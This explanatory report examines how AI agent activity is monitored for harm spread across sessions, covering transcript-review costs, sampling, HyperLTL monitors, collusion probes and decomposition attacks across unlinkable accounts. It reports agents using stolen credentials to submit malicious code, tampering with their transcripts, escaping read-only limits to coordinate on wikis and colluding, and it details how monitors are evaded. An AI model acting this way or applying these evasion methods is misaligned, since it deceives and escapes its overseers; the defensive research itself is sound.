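The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues is the best-documented example of what interpretation costs. In six days, the three investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free. That is about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, not counting the time of the investigators or of the OpenAI staff who assembled the data.

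The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the average transcript had five million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would take about 16 minutes at the higher rate. Most of the effort therefore probably went into new questions, closer readings and checks of earlier answers.

The AI agents that did the reading produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One of these agents left a large part of the data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

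Another mistake involved the agents' joint behaviour. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the first AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious. The investigators then had a second reader look at the case, and it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the step.

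Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that their readers lied to them, though they noticed no instance of it. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But nobody could have read that much in six days, so without these unreliable readers, hardly any of the material would have been read.

OpenAI's later review of its own logs is far larger. The company has to search 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, and pays more than $500,000 a day to do so. The cost comes from a company blog post in the week of 28 September 2026, which the Guardian reported on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report. According to newmoney's *AI agents*, which quotes more of the post, OpenAI is working through the records month by month with the help of AI, and estimates that one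 person would need about 66 million years to read them if they were all plain English text.

This is too much even for AI to read closely. If 50 petabytes were plain text at four bytes per token, reading it once at 400 million tokens a minute would take about 60 years. OpenAI must therefore discard most of the material using searches that need less computing, or use far more computing power, or both. Among other things, it looks for cases where its models gained access to websites or handled passwords and other credentials. This kind of search works well for finding misconduct by one agent, but it could easily miss a plan whose steps all used legitimate access.

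Storage costs much less than the review, which costs about $15 million. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 50 petabytes costs $1 million a month.

Slow interpretation also delays the response. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales government website and obtained unpublished data on bushfires. Records of this existed from June, but OpenAI didn't discover it until 29 September, and it told the government after a further 48-hour review. The Guardian attributed the gap between this disclosure and an earlier one, about Australia's Medicare statistics, to the volume of data.

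### Sampling

A company can save money by looking at only part of the activity. According to NDTV Profit, the first layer of OpenAI's system screens activity cheaply, and the next layer also reviews a random 5% of what the first doesn't flag.

A random 5% sample of records is very good at finding behaviour that many agents share. If 700 agents take part in an attack and any one of their records would reveal the attack, the chance that the sample contains none of those records is less than one in a trillion. The reviewer still has to recognise that the record shows an attack.

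The same sample will usually miss a forbidden pair. If the harm shows only when two particular records are read together, the chance that the sample includes both is 5% of 5%, or one in 400.

The company can improve these odds by sampling by something that records share. For example, it might choose 5% of its customers at random and keep every record that concerns them. In the salary example, both answers went to the same caller, so the monitor would have a 5% chance of having both, twenty times higher than before, for about the same storage. However, the company has to know in advance what the pieces of a harm are likely to share. The method would fail if the caller used two accounts.

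Sampling also suits questions about patterns. To test whether two reviewers are independent, the wholesaler can compare their verdicts on a random sample of a few hundred payments. That may be enough to show that one reviewer's verdicts follow the other's.

### Summaries

An agent's monitor can send a short summary instead of the full trace, and for some rules this doesn't change the verdict. To check that two agents never have write access at the same time, for example, the monitors need to send only the vector clocks at the start and end of each turn, because the fast algorithm for conjunctions uses nothing else. For a spending limit, they need to send only a count.

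The weakness is that somebody has to decide what a summary includes before the harm occurs. A summary of the agent's disclosures that reads "gave the caller a pay total" omits which employees the total covered, so nobody can tell that two totals together reveal a salary. A language model can write more detailed summaries than a fixed program, but it can make the same errors in writing them that AI readers make, and the original may no longer be available for correcting them.

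The information in a summary should also come from a system that the agents cannot reach. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some replaced part of the system that carried out their tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. A summary based on such a transcript would repeat the false command.

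### Watching what the agents share

A company can also leave most agents unmonitored and instead monitor the systems they share, such as a payment system, a database or a package repository. One log may then cover thousands of agents, and the log is much harder for an agent to falsify if the agent can't access the server that records it.

Outsiders showed how much such a view can reveal. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public wikis by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on a little-used German-language wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet but found a way to post. They asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways to get past their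 restrictions. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it.

The researchers reconstructed all this from the site's edit history, without any transcripts. On a wiki with two edits a year, counting edits would have been enough to raise an alarm. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents were in training or under test, and without the agents' reasoning they could only guess at motives. The agents also used several sites, and some deleted pages are lost because those sites don't save short edits. Anyone who monitors only one shared resource will similarly miss what agents do when they move to another.

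The three partial views differ in which of the wholesaler's joint harms they can catch:

| Joint harm | Random 5% of records | Summaries from each agent's monitor | Log of a shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total passes a limit | Gives an estimate, good for large totals | Exact, apart from reports still on their way | Exact if all spending goes through one payment system |
| Two databases are offline together | Rarely | Yes, if they include the start and end of each outage | Yes, if both databases report to one status service |
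| An account is deleted before its invoices are copied | Rarely | Yes, if they include clocks | Yes, if one system handles both steps |
| Two answers together reveal a salary | Rarely, unless the sample follows callers | Only if they list the exact facts disclosed | Only if all answers leave through one channel |
| One reviewer copies another | Yes, if the sample keeps both reviews of many payments | Only if they list what each reviewer read | Yes, if the notes file logs every read |

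For the wholesaler, logs of shared resources are the best place to start. It has few such resources, they cover most of its joint rules, and it needs them for its business anyway.

Shared resources can also help investigators decide which transcripts to read closely. To assemble the larger set for Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI searched its July test runs for the name of the storage area that held the message board. The search picked out 1,196 transcripts from a test with tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators could use them to trace nearly all the messages they checked. It worked because every agent on the board had to use that name. If someone divides a harmful task among chat sessions that share no resource, investigators have no such name to search for.

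## How well can monitors find harm spread over separate sessions?

In the salary example, a caller works out one person's pay by subtracting one total from another. The caller can ask for the two totals in separate sessions, one on Monday and one on Thursday, and these sessions exchange no messages.

If someone has listed which combinations of answers no caller may receive, and the wholesaler knows which sessions belong to the same caller, a monitor can enforce the rule exactly and with little computation. Language models can also look for combinations that nobody has listed. In tests from 2025 and 2026, they found many but missed more when attackers adapted, and at a large service they would raise more false alarms than reviewers could handle.

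Vector clocks don't help here, because no messages connect the sessions. The order of the sessions doesn't matter anyway, since the caller can subtract the totals whichever comes first. We could treat a year of sessions as one joint run, but nobody knows in advance how many sessions there will be or which two will matter. The monitor needs a rule about any two sessions in a growing collection, and such a rule is a hyperproperty.

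### A formula for any two sessions

HyperLTL is a notation for such rules. It extends LTL, the notation for sequences of events, with names for traces, so that one formula can refer to several of them. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, describe monitors for it. If *A* is the event of obtaining the total for five people and *B* the event of obtaining the total for four of them, the wholesaler's rule is:

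```
∀π. ∀π′. (client_π = client_π′) → ¬(◇A_π ∧ ◇B_π′)
```

In words, the formula means "For every session π and every session π′, if both have the same client, then it is not the case that π at some point obtains part A and π′ at some point obtains part B." The symbol ∀ means "for every", ◇ means "at some point", and the small π or π′ shows which session an event belongs to. π and π′ may be the same session, so the rule also forbids obtaining both parts in one conversation. HyperLTL has only facts that are true or false, so the comparison of clients is shorthand for comparing their numbers digit by digit in binary.

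Ordinary software can leak information in this way too. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a leak that Bonakdarpour found in a website for managing conference papers. Two of his papers were still "pending", but the presentation-slot column read "not yet assigned" for one and was empty for the other. In older rows of the same table, that column read "not yet assigned" for an accepted paper and was empty for a rejected one. By comparing the rows, he could work out both decisions before the conference announced them.

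### Why the monitor must keep old sessions

A monitor for an ordinary LTL rule only has to store how far the rule has progressed, not the events themselves. A HyperLTL monitor may need an old session again at any time. For example, a session that obtained part A in January is harmless until another session obtains part B in June.

How much a monitor has to store depends on the rule it checks. If any two clients who place the same order must get the same price, the monitor has to store one price for every different order it has encountered. Finkbeiner and colleagues point out that such storage is unavoidable for rules of this form. If all clients must get the same price whatever they order, the monitor can store just the first session and compare every later one with it.

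Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a program that finds such savings automatically. It discards a session if another stored session restricts future ones at least as strictly. Under the salary rule, a session in which the client obtained neither part adds no restriction, and two sessions in which the same client obtained part A add the same one. The monitor therefore needs to keep at most one session per client until someone breaks the rule. The program gives the same verdicts as one that stores every session, and it can always provide real sessions as evidence.

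Two further techniques reduce the program's work. If a rule treats both sessions alike, as the price rule does, one comparison per pair is enough. The salary rule needs two, because either session could be the one that obtained part A. The program can also store sessions as a tree, where sessions share a branch until their events differ.

The shape of the stored log affects how hard it is to check. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner proved the following:

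- On a tree, checking a fixed rule is L-complete. Besides the log, a program needs only enough working memory for a few pointers into it, an amount that grows with the logarithm of the log's size.
- If sessions also share their endings, the log becomes an acyclic graph. It takes up less space but is harder to check, because a small graph can represent an enormous number of sessions. Checking is NL-complete, which is still easy, for rules that only use "for every". It is PSPACE-complete if the rule can switch between "for every" and "there is" any number of times, and all known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.
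- If the length of the rule counts as part of the problem, checking is PSPACE-complete for both kinds of log. On a tree, rules that only use "for every" remain easy as long as the number of sessions they compare is fixed. If that number can grow, the problem is coNP-complete.

Rules that switch between "for every" and "there is" are also hard to monitor. One such rule is "for every session that used the client's real address book, there is a session with an empty address book and the same visible output". If sessions keep arriving, a monitor can never conclude that this rule is broken, because a missing match may still arrive, or that it holds, because the next session may lack a match. Finkbeiner and colleagues note that most rules of this kind are impossible to monitor when the number of sessions has no limit.

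### Fifty trillion pairs

An L-complete problem can still take a long time. Among ten million sessions there are

10,000,000 × 9,999,999 / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹³

pairs, or about fifty trillion. If a program needs a microsecond per pair, one processor takes 579 days and a thousand processors take 14 hours. A language model that charged a tenth of a cent per pair would cost $50 billion. If the harm needs three sessions, there are more than 10²⁰ combinations.

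Grouping sessions by client removes nearly all of this work. If the ten million sessions come from a million clients with ten sessions each, every client has 45 pairs, for a total of 45 million. An index reduces the work further. The monitor files each session under the client and the part obtained, so when a client obtains part B, the monitor only has to look up whether that client has ever obtained part A.

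Both shortcuts miss some harms. Grouping fails if the caller uses two accounts that the service cannot link. It also saves little work for very large clients, since a company with a million sessions has 500 billion pairs to compare. An index covers only the kinds of information that somebody thought to include. If one answer names the team and another describes it as "everyone in the Leeds office", the index may put them under different headings. If nobody realised that the two totals reveal a salary, the index will have no heading for them.

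### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

Language models can judge what a request means, so they don't depend on a list of forbidden parts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works when one user spreads a harmful task over many requests.

Brown and colleagues first needed questions that would make it worthwhile for an attacker to split a request into harmless-looking parts. They had a language model generate 4,800 candidates and kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, well-guarded models refused it, and weak models got it wrong. This left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and some on cybersecurity. Attackers who asked GPT-5 the biology questions directly got 1.3% of the answers, compared with 50.6% when they split the questions up and had a weaker model combine the replies.

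The study measures detection by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Llama Guard, a model made for filtering requests, scored 0.60 on single parts of split questions, and 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. It did better on requests that tried to trick a model into answering a harmful question outright, scoring 0.71 before training and 0.89 after.

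Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of individual requests. For each simulated user, the monitor saved the 30 most suspicious of up to 400 requests and gave them to a language model to read together. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama-3-70B read them, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, so saving requests helps much more if the model reading them can use them.

A simpler monitor that kept only a user's latest requests failed when attackers added enough innocent ones, because these pushed the harmful requests out of its memory. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead prevents this, but innocent requests still raised the number of false alarms for every model tested. The defence also assumes that the service can link all of a person's requests to each other.

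### Three readers, 54 scenarios

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents CSTM-Bench, a test made specifically for harm spread across sessions. Each of its two versions has 54 scenarios. In 26, someone spreads an attack over several sessions, 14 contain only ordinary work, and 14 contain legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request. Each scenario has a written policy for the agent that defines what counts as a violation.

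In the diluted version, ordinary sessions surround the attack sessions. In the rewritten version, a language model reworded the attack sessions that looked suspicious on their own, so that they read like authorised work. It had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses, so that the sessions still contained evidence linking them.

Azarafrooz compared three ways of reading the sessions, all using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

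- A single-session judge reads one session at a time and raises an alarm if any of them violates the policy.
- A full-log reader gets all the sessions in order and gives one verdict.
- A memory reader gets up to 50 messages, chosen by a program that measures how far each message departs from examples of permitted requests.

| Reader | Attacks found, diluted (of 26) | Attacks found, rewritten (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms, look-alikes (of 14) |
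|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session judge | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full-log reader | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Memory reader | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The false alarms are the same for both versions because the harmless scenarios didn't change. After the rewriting, the judge and the full-log reader missed nearly half of the attacks they had found before, while the memory reader missed only about a quarter.

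Even the longest log took up less than 15% of what the full-log reader's model can read at once. Yet in six of the rewritten scenarios, the judge flagged at least one session, while the same model raised no alarm when it read all the sessions together. Azarafrooz concludes that the ordinary and reworded sessions drowned out the suspicious one. Part of the difference may just be that the judge is quicker to raise alarms, since it has more than 20 chances per scenario and also flagged more harmless work.

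The full-log reader found five of the 12 attacks that the judge missed. The two together would have found 19 attacks, as many as the memory reader alone, but with more false alarms. All three together would have found 21.

The memory reader's advantage is promising but uncertain. The memory reader and the full-log reader disagreed on eight of the rewritten attacks, and the memory reader was right about seven. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz warns that the figures indicate only a direction and don't measure rates in real traffic. All the sessions are synthetic, every reader uses a model from one company, and nobody tuned the readers' instructions.

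It is also unclear why the memory reader did better. No attack scenario had more than 40 messages, so a memory with room for 50 never had to remove any to make room. The gain must come from leaving out ordinary messages, putting the most unusual ones at the top, or the memory reader's different instructions. Azarafrooz lists the instructions as an open question. A test with thousands of messages per client would show whether a small memory still holds the right messages.

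The test also makes the task easier in one respect, because each scenario contains only the few dozen sessions that a reader has to consider together. A real service first has to pick those sessions out from millions.

### Alarms at the wrong time

In CSTM-Bench, the full-log reader and the memory reader give one verdict per scenario, so the results don't show whether an alarm would come in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures timing, but within a single trace rather than across sessions. Its roughly 6,200 traces cover two kinds of attack. In one, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In the other, the agent reads a document or message containing planted instructions.

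Each harmful trace has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent first commits to harm at message 25 and completes the plan at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late.

They tested 17 monitor configurations. The following results come from one model, Gemma 4, with each monitor allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless traces:

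| What the monitor rates | Split tasks found | First alarm in the window | Planted instructions found | First alarm in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, without the history | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| All requests together, with the history | 96% | 17% | No usable setting | No usable setting |
| The agent's latest action, with the history | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
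| Suspicious passages that a first step extracts | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

History helps a good deal, but what the monitor judges also matters. A monitor that judges users' requests can't recognise an attack whose instructions arrive in a document, and it did little better than chance on such attacks. One that judges the agent's actions can handle these attacks as well as those that users request. Azarafrooz's readers judge users' messages, so they may also miss attacks that arrive in documents.

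Nearly all the mistimed alarms on split tasks came too early, which may not be a serious fault. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these early alarms and found that they often flagged preparatory steps, and that only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the trace. An early alarm is welcome if it only alerts a person, but one that halts the agent may stop work that would never have become harmful.

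In another set of traces, the agent refused the harmful request as soon as it came up. Most monitors still flagged 28 to 48% of these traces, even when they were supposed to judge only the agent's actions. The monitors reacted to how bad the request sounded. Those flags could still be useful to a service that wants to find harmful clients as well as harmful actions.

The percentages are probably somewhat optimistic. Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds on the same traces they used for testing, and choosing them on separate traces lowered the share of well-timed alarms on split tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. A single model wrote all the agents' replies. Language models marked where the harm began on split tasks, and two of them chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 traces checked.

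### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

One of the five rewritten attacks that all three of Azarafrooz's readers missed was collusion between agents that never openly agreed on a plan. If agents' messages don't reveal their cooperation, a company that runs the model itself can examine its activations, the numbers the model computes while it writes. Earlier studies reported that probes, small programs trained to recognise a pattern in activations, detect secret collusion almost perfectly.

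*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that those results are misleading. In its main test, three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote for one of two options. Some agents have secret instructions to steer the group towards the worse option. The test has 2,500 discussions, and a second test has 1,476 in which agents review software changes. Mohsin and Rahman found three ways an evaluation can make a monitor look better than it is.

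If the evaluation takes place after the vote, a simple rule that flags any group in which someone voted for the worse option scores an AUC of 0.990. The rule detects nothing before the vote.

A monitor may also detect that an agent received a secret instruction to collude, rather than that it decided to follow it. In earlier tests, every agent that received the instruction colluded and no other agent did, so a monitor could succeed by detecting the instruction alone. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A published probe could not tell the refusers from the colluders (AUC 0.46). Their own version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that had an honest reason to coordinate. A new probe, trained with refusers as counterexamples, separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUC 1.00), but its AUC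 fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

A comparison with monitors that read text may be unfair, because the text may contain no evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote. Even the best possible monitor of the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts with false alarms in 1% of honest groups.

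The activations do contain some information about the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave other agents the instruction and let them choose whether to follow it, then trained a probe to distinguish agents that joined from those that refused. The probe scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. As a monitor before the vote, it caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe trained with refusers caught 86%, mostly by recognising the instruction. Recognising the instruction is still useful if receiving a secret instruction is itself a warning sign, but it doesn't help with agents that begin to cooperate without one, as OpenAI's did in July.

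Probes did very well (AUC 0.995) on agents that had learned the hidden goal through training and received no instruction. Mohsin and Rahman caution that these probes may be detecting some other effect of that training.

A monitor can combine the scores of several agents without knowing how many are colluding or trying every possible group. One of the methods that Mohsin and Rahman adapt looks for the group whose average score is furthest above everyone else's, with an allowance for group size. For any given size, that group consists of the agents with the highest scores, so the monitor only has to sort the agents by score and check one group of each size. This shortcut relies on each agent having its own score, so it would miss two sessions that look harmless separately and are dangerous only as a pair.

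### One harmful client in ten thousand

Harmful cases make up about half of most test sets, or at least a large share, but only a small share of real traffic. Suppose a service has a million clients, and 100 of them are spreading a harmful task over several sessions. The table below uses detection rates from the studies above to show roughly what the service's reviewers would face. The 10% row uses the monitor that rates an agent's latest action, and the other two rows use the probe trained with refusers. These rates come from different tasks, so they are only illustrations.

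| False-alarm rate | Share of attacks found | Harmful clients flagged | Harmless clients flagged | Alarms that are correct | Review time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 94 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,065 | 25,000 hours |
| 1% | 86% | 86 | 10,000 | 1 in 117 | 2,500 hours |
| 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 | 270 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of even 1%, a monitor flags 10,000 of a million harmless clients, which is a hundred times the number of harmful clients. Reviewers who find nothing in 116 of every 117 cases are also likely to become careless about the harmful one.

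For half of its alarms to be correct, a monitor that finds 70 of the 100 harmful clients can flag only 70 harmless ones, which means a false-alarm rate of about 0.007%. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor is this good would require running it on about 43,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman used 3,894 harmless discussions for their strictest test, and CSTM-Bench has 28 harmless scenarios. The memory reader raised no alarms in its 14 ordinary scenarios, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 19%.

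The number of false alarms also depends on what the monitor counts as one case. If a million clients have ten sessions each and the monitor judges every pair of sessions from the same client, instead of each client as a whole, it has 45 million pairs to judge, and a 1% false alarm rate produces 450,000 false alarms. If it also pairs sessions from different clients, there are about 50 trillion pairs, and even one false alarm per million pairs produces 50 million.

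A second check can reduce false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it clears 99% of the 10,000 harmless clients flagged at the 1% rate, 100 remain. But both checks may flag a client whose legitimate work looks like an attack, such as a security tester, especially if they use the same model.

### Overlooked evidence and undefined harm

Monitors can miss harm spread across sessions for two reasons, which need different fixes. The first is a failure of attention, where the record contains the evidence and the monitor's rule describes what to look for, but the monitor misses the evidence among everything else. The second is a failure of specification, where the rule or the record doesn't separate harmful cases from harmless ones, so even a monitor that overlooked nothing would misclassify some of them.

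The full-log reader missed six attacks that the judge found, and these misses look like failures of attention. Pramod and colleagues mention a related experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland, in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Giving monitors more of the history didn't help. Only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught the agent.

Other misses are probably failures of specification. Many of the rewritten sessions in CSTM-Bench present the attack as authorised work, as GTG-1002 did with its supposed security tests. If the log doesn't show who authorised what, it can't be used to check such a claim. The recorded runs that Kekatos and colleagues checked had the same problem, with hardly any approvals and no reliable times, so a rule such as "no payment without an earlier approval" flagged practically every payment. On banking tasks,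 the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

Adding information to the record helps only if attackers can't write it themselves. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule that accepts a payee if the account details appeared earlier in the trace. An attacker who planted one line of text could get past this rule in 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A stricter rule, which accepts the details only if they came from the lookup that was supposed to supply them, stopped this evasion without missing more attacks or flagging more harmless runs.

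To tell the two failures apart, an evaluator can give the same monitor only the few sessions that make up a missed attack. If the monitor now raises an alarm, the problem was attention, and a better selection of sessions should help. If it still doesn't, the company needs a clearer rule, a fuller record or a more capable monitor. CSTM-Bench labels the messages that belong to each attack, so other researchers could run this test with it.

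A HyperLTL monitor checks every session, however long the log is, but somebody has to define parts A and B for it. A language model can recognize the parts without such definitions but can miss sessions in a long log. The wholesaler could combine the two by having a model note which facts each session disclosed and using a formula to check the combinations. If the model records each disclosure correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the combined monitor would catch about 90% of harms that need two disclosures and 77% of those that need five.

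## What stays hidden from a monitor that sees every request?

Monitors can find many harmful tasks that a user has split over several sessions, as long as the service can link the sessions. If the user spreads the requests over accounts that the service cannot connect, a monitor may see every request and still be unable to tell whether anyone will combine the answers. The combining happens outside the service, so a better model or more computing power cannot reveal it. The service needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an identity check, or it has to limit what each user can obtain.

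### Two worlds with the same requests

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this using two terms. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from one account. An access coalition is whoever can combine a set of answers, whether one person with several accounts or several people who share what they receive. If twenty people in an office use one account, their requests form a single linkable group, but the office may contain many access coalitions.

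Suppose one account gets the total pay of the wholesaler's team of five, and another gets the total for four of them. Both accounts might belong to the same caller, who subtracts the totals and learns the fifth salary. Or they might belong to an accountant and a department head who never share the figures. The wholesaler receives the same requests either way, with the same wording, times and account names.

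No monitor can tell these worlds apart:

1. Choose any rule for the monitor. If the rule uses chance, give it the same random numbers in both worlds.
2. The first request is identical in both worlds, so the monitor makes the same decision about it.
3. The second request is identical too, and so is the record up to that point, including the first decision. The monitor therefore decides the same way again.
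4. The same reasoning applies to every later request, so all the decisions match.
5. If the monitor releases both totals, the salary leaks in the first world but not in the second.

The proof also covers anything the service computes from the requests, such as a draft answer, the model's activations or a measure of how similar two requests are. A monitor that refuses every request prevents the leak, but it can't determine which world it is in. The observers' combined records are clearly insufficient in this case, although no algorithm can decide for every system whether such records are sufficient.

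The theorem doesn't imply that the two worlds are equally likely. If two new accounts ask related questions a minute apart in the same unusual phrasing, they are probably connected, and a monitor may act on that. Careless attackers will leave such clues. The theorem matters most for careful attackers, and for harmless users who look suspicious by coincidence.

### The price of blocking without knowing

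Suppose in one month 30 harmless callers need the total for five people and 12 need the total for four, each through a separate account. One attacker asks for both totals, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from the others. The wholesaler can stop the attack by refusing everyone the total for four, but this also turns away 12 harmless callers. If it tosses a coin each month to decide whether to do this, on average it stops half the attacks and refuses six harmless requests a month.

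No rule can do better. Let *p* be the chance that the monitor refuses a request for the first total, and *q* the chance that it refuses one for the second. It stops the attack with a probability of at most *p* + *q*, and it refuses 30*p* + 12*q* harmless requests on average, which is at least 12(*p* + *q*). If *B* is the average number of harmless refusals, the share of attacks that succeed is therefore at least

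1 − *B*/12.

Sun and colleagues prove a version for many tasks at once. It replaces 12 with the number of harmless requests for each task's least requested piece, summed over all tasks.

The result changes if the service can recognise its harmless users. Suppose the same accountants ask for the totals every month from the same accounts. The wholesaler can then refuse only new accounts, which stops an attacker who uses one and does little harm to the accountants, since each is new only once. If the harmless users also use new accounts, the wholesaler can no longer identify the attacker this way.

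In the data that Sun and colleagues used, a rule against newcomers could stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of comparable harmless requests, if these came from stable groups. If every harmless user arrived with a fresh identity, the rule had to block 17.5% of them. A service that limited such blocking to 1% could then apply the rule only about 6% of the time and would stop about 6% of attacks. Across 800 randomly drawn groupings, the median attack success rate at the 1% limit was 80%. A business service with long-standing customers is therefore easier to protect than a public chatbot with many new or anonymous users. But even with stable groups, the protection disappears if attackers can make repeated attempts.

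### Ten policies and 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues also tested actual monitors. They wrote synthetic programming tasks with a harmful overall purpose, and kept those that commercial models refused as a whole but a commercial service answered piece by piece. The main set has 91 tasks with 365 pieces. For the same pieces, they collected 11,393 matched requests with harmless purposes, and ran the resulting code to check that it did the same job. They added ordinary requests unrelated to the tasks.

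For every piece, the researchers treated each of the equivalent requests in turn as the attacker's, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising how attackers phrase things. A policy counted as usable only if it wrongly blocked at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

The ten policies were no defence at all, eight monitors, and one privileged policy that received an exact list of which piece each request would supply. When attackers had one attempt, the main test gave these results:

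| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Four monitors that blocked no matched requests | 100% | 0% |
| A monitor that keeps a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Three monitors that exceeded the 1% cap | 93.9–94.6% | 1.3–1.4% |
| The exact list, with one ledger for all users | 0% | 22.3% |

The privileged policy keeps a ledger of the pieces it has released and refuses any request that would complete a task. If all users share one ledger, the policy refuses to give anyone the last piece once other people have obtained the rest, even if those people never meet. With a separate ledger for each linkable group, it blocked no harmless requests, but every attack that used fresh identities succeeded. If a monitor could identify who would combine the answers, it could stop every attack without blocking anyone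 else.

The researchers repeated the test on 11 families of tasks that they had not used to train or adjust the monitors. Every policy that stayed within both caps let at least 99% of attacks through. The monitor with the running summary stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also blocked 65% of the matched harmless requests.

Five of the eight scoring methods separated the pieces from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, but the monitors couldn't identify which person asking for a piece was the attacker. Across 1,381 settings tried on the new task families, the median monitor blocked attackers' requests only 1.03 times as often as matched harmless ones.

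Several monitors used a small language model because a larger one would have cost too much, so stronger versions might do somewhat better. But even the privileged policy, which recognised every piece perfectly, couldn't meet the cap. The tasks are synthetic, and the study doesn't measure how often real attackers use unlinked accounts.

In one replay, the ledger for all users would have stopped every attack, but it would have blocked about a quarter of the requests for protected pieces from people who need them for legitimate work. A provider might object to the way the study counts wrongful blocks, since requests for those pieces made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic and the blocked ones only 0.016%. To get these results, the provider would also need a complete list of dangerous tasks and a perfect way to recognise their pieces.

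### Evidence from outside the requests

The proof assumes that the monitor has only the requests, their order, the linkable groups and other account data, and whatever it can compute from these. The theorem does not cover evidence that depends on who ends up with the answers and reaches the service by another route. A service can also make new identities harder to obtain, or restrict the answers so that fewer people can assemble a complete set.

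*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to govern AI systems in use and finds that large providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But Ansari considers them ready only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company that runs the model cooperates.

#### Verified identity

An identity check can reveal that several accounts belong to one person, but not whether two people share their answers. The two-worlds proof therefore applies again, with people in place of accounts. The check still helps, because finding an accomplice is harder than getting another email address.

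Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to submit a physical identity document before using its advanced models through its API, according to iFeng's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026). Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. One person could therefore verify about four organisations a year with one document, although OpenAI could link them if it kept a record of the document.

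Checks on ordinary users are more selective. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been able to ask for a passport or driving licence and a selfie since 8 July 2026. The company described this as a way for a small number of flagged users to appeal. OpenAI also checks the age of some ChatGPT users, but according to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), it learns only that the user is an adult. This protects privacy, but OpenAI can't use the result to link two accounts held by the same adult.

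A selective check misses people who open another account without attracting attention. In Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026), a Russian employer recalls that when Anthropic blocked one of his staff, the employee registered again. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) cites an analysis in which the payment company Stripe suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies, though many of these people may just have wanted more free use.

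One verified account can also hide many people. Relay services often forward their customers' requests to an AI provider through a shared credential. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source programs for such relays and found that none gave each customer a separate credential by default. The provider may therefore know who runs the relay without knowing anything about the customers sending requests through it.

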